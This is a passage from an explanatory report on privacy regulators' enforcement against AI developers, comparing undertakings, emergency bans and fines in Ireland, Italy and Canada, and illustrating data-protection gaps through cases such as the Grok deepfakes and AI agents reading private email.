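| Canada, X and xAI | Sexual deepfakes | 5 | Findings and commitments | Unresolved; audits and reports to follow |

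Temporary bans and undertakings took days or weeks, whereas the larger fines took about two years. This is partly because an emergency ban requires evidence of an urgent risk, while a fine requires the authority to prove a past violation and justify the amount.

### Getting changes without fines

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has the most opportunities to influence developers without fining them, because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. In August 2024 the DPC made an urgent application to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. The Cross-Border Data Forum calls the application the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI. Meta paused its training that summer without the DPC having to go to court.

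Most of the DPC's work on AI is less formal. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Data Protection Commission, 2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from the DPC's inquiries, in which companies show it their plans before they launch a product. Between 2021 and 2025, the DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services this way. The companies included OpenAI, X, Google, Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek, according to the report's announcement (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Most of these contacts ended with recommendations.

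Transparency problems came up in 72% of the supervisory decisions, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. Some companies had reasons for saying little, since a fraudster who knows how a detection system works may be able to evade it. The DPC replied that companies must inform people before processing their data, and that later explanations do not make up for a missing notice.

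The most concrete recent result came on 4 December 2026 and concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf and can now connect to email and private messages. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), several companies had planned to train models on data their agents extracted from these messages, but committed not to after some weeks of talks. The DPC said that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR.

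This could protect Marian even though she has never used an agent. If a patient connects one to an email account, the agent can read Marian's emails to that patient, including her mobile number and details of the patient's treatment. She would not know about the agent, so she could not object in time, and a fine two years later would not undo the training.

Other European authorities also want more of this kind of work. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), they agreed on the Helsinki Statement in July 2025, promising simpler guidance and more engagement with individuals and organisations.

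But the companies in the successful cases did not act purely voluntarily. OpenAI made its changes after the Garante had banned ChatGPT, and X gave its undertaking after the DPC had gone to court. These cases show that regulators can succeed without a fine when they use their other legal powers.

### What undertakings cannot do

The Cross-Border Data Forum accepts that these interventions changed products, but objects that an agreement with one company sets no legal precedent and gives other developers little guidance on what the rules require. X's undertaking did not settle whether a developer may train on public posts, so another company could do so and argue that its own safeguards are better.

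Agreements are also hard for outsiders to check. The DPC's December statement does not name the companies that made commitments or set out their terms, so Marian cannot find out whether the agent her patient uses is covered. The DPC says it will work to ensure that the companies keep their commitments and will take further action "where necessary", but if a company broke them, the DPC might be the only one to notice.

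Critics also doubt that companies fear the DPC's fines. PPC Land (2026) cites noyb's figure that, by September 2025, Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large companies. This is partly because many of the fines were under appeal, and a regulator generally has to wait for the courts before collecting. But the delay also benefits companies, which can keep earning money from the product during the appeal.

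Courts have further reduced the threat of fines. In the same month as the OpenAI ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon over targeted advertising. The court largely agreed that Amazon had violated the GDPR but held that the regulator had not properly assessed fault or proportionality. A later PPC Land article, citing data from Alliance Risk, reports that courts had annulled or were still considering about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018.

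A fine deters a company roughly in proportion to the amount and the chance of having to pay it. If a developer expects a €15 million fine but thinks there is only a one in ten chance that a court will uphold it, the expected cost is €1.5 million. A large developer might accept that to launch a few weeks earlier. An immediate ban is a more serious threat because the company loses users and revenue at once, but a regulator can justify one only in urgent cases.

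X's history supports the critics. Its 2024 undertaking covered training on posts, and X avoided trouble over that training only by giving up what the DPC objected to. Fifteen months later, X and xAI launched an image-editing button without adequate safeguards. A fine in 2024 might not have prevented this, since the two problems were different, but the undertaking clearly did not make the companies cautious about privacy in general.

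Regulators could combine the two approaches by publishing the terms of undertakings, along with the companies' names and the legal reasoning. Other developers would then know what the authority expects, and outside researchers could test whether the companies comply. Some companies might become less willing to show the DPC their unreleased products, which would weaken supervision if it depends on early access.

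### What Canada's commissioner cannot do

Canada's federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, relies on persuasion much more than his European counterparts. If a company refuses his recommendations, he cannot order changes or impose a fine. Someone has to take the matter to the Federal Court, which considers it from the beginning.

In the Grok case, X and xAI refused to suspend their image generator, and the regulator could not force them to. With the power to issue orders, he could have required the suspension and left the companies to prove their case. Italy's Garante did something similar with Clothoff.

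In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), Dufresne asked for the power to issue orders and impose fines so that he could bring companies into compliance. An order deals with a product that is already causing harm, while the prospect of a fine gives other companies a reason to add safeguards before launch.

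His limited current powers also weaken the commitments he obtained. If one of the audits that X and xAI promised finds that the safeguards fail, he can publish that finding and negotiate again, but he cannot force the companies to fix them.

Canada's regulator has sometimes worked quickly despite lacking the power to issue orders or penalties. Dufresne finished his Grok investigation in five months, while Ireland's inquiry into the same images was still open after more than nine. This may be partly because a finding without a penalty requires less procedure and gives a company less to contest. If Bill C-36 passes, the new commission that replaces him could issue orders and penalties, which would give companies more reason to challenge its decisions in court. That might lead to some of the delays seen in Europe.

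### Failures of power and failures of fit

A problem is a failure of powers or procedure, which legislators can fix, if a regulator could solve it given undisputed jurisdiction, full access to the developer's systems and orders that take effect the next day. If the problem would remain even then, the law does not fit the technology.

Legal changes that don't depend on how a language model works could address these enforcement problems. The annulment of the OpenAI fine is clearly procedural. The EU could amend the GDPR to let a national authority finish a case about violations that have already ended, or the Court of Justice could interpret the existing text that way. Italy could give the Garante the power to have websites blocked, which would close the gap in the DeepSeek order except for users who get around the block. Canada could let its regulator issue orders and fines.

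The Grok deepfakes are also mostly a case of regulators lacking power. Within three weeks of learning about the abusive requests, xAI added filters to block them. The filters may have been imperfect, but the companies could have added them before the launch, and a regulator with stronger powers could have required them to.

The ideal regulator could solve only part of the problem with Marian's phone number. It could order a developer to filter its training data and could test the finished model for leaks. OpenAI refused to let the Canadian investigators examine its systems, and a power to demand access would remove that obstacle. But the regulator could not make a developer find every trace of her number in the weights if the developer does not know how, and it could not recall copies of a model that the developer has already published.

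The invented conviction fits the law worst. A regulator can require a developer to block the statement once Marian reports it, to reduce errors generally, or to have its model refuse questions about private individuals. It can't get a chatbot that answers freely about everyone and never says anything false, because no developer can build one. If legislators want chatbots to keep answering questions about private individuals, they have to decide how many errors are acceptable and who pays for the damage. The GDPR's duty to take every reasonable step leaves regulators to work out how many errors are acceptable, and larger fines would not make the answer clearer.

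The ideal regulator would also leave the voice fraud partly unsolved. It could require cloning services to check that a speaker has agreed, but it could not stop fraudsters from using services that don't comply, and Marian's father would still have to recover his €9,000 under some other law.

What regulators can enforce can change as the technology does. If researchers develop a reliable way to remove one person's details from a trained model, a developer could comply with an order to delete Marian's number, and an authority could check that it had. If the developer refused, the authority would face an ordinary enforcement problem.
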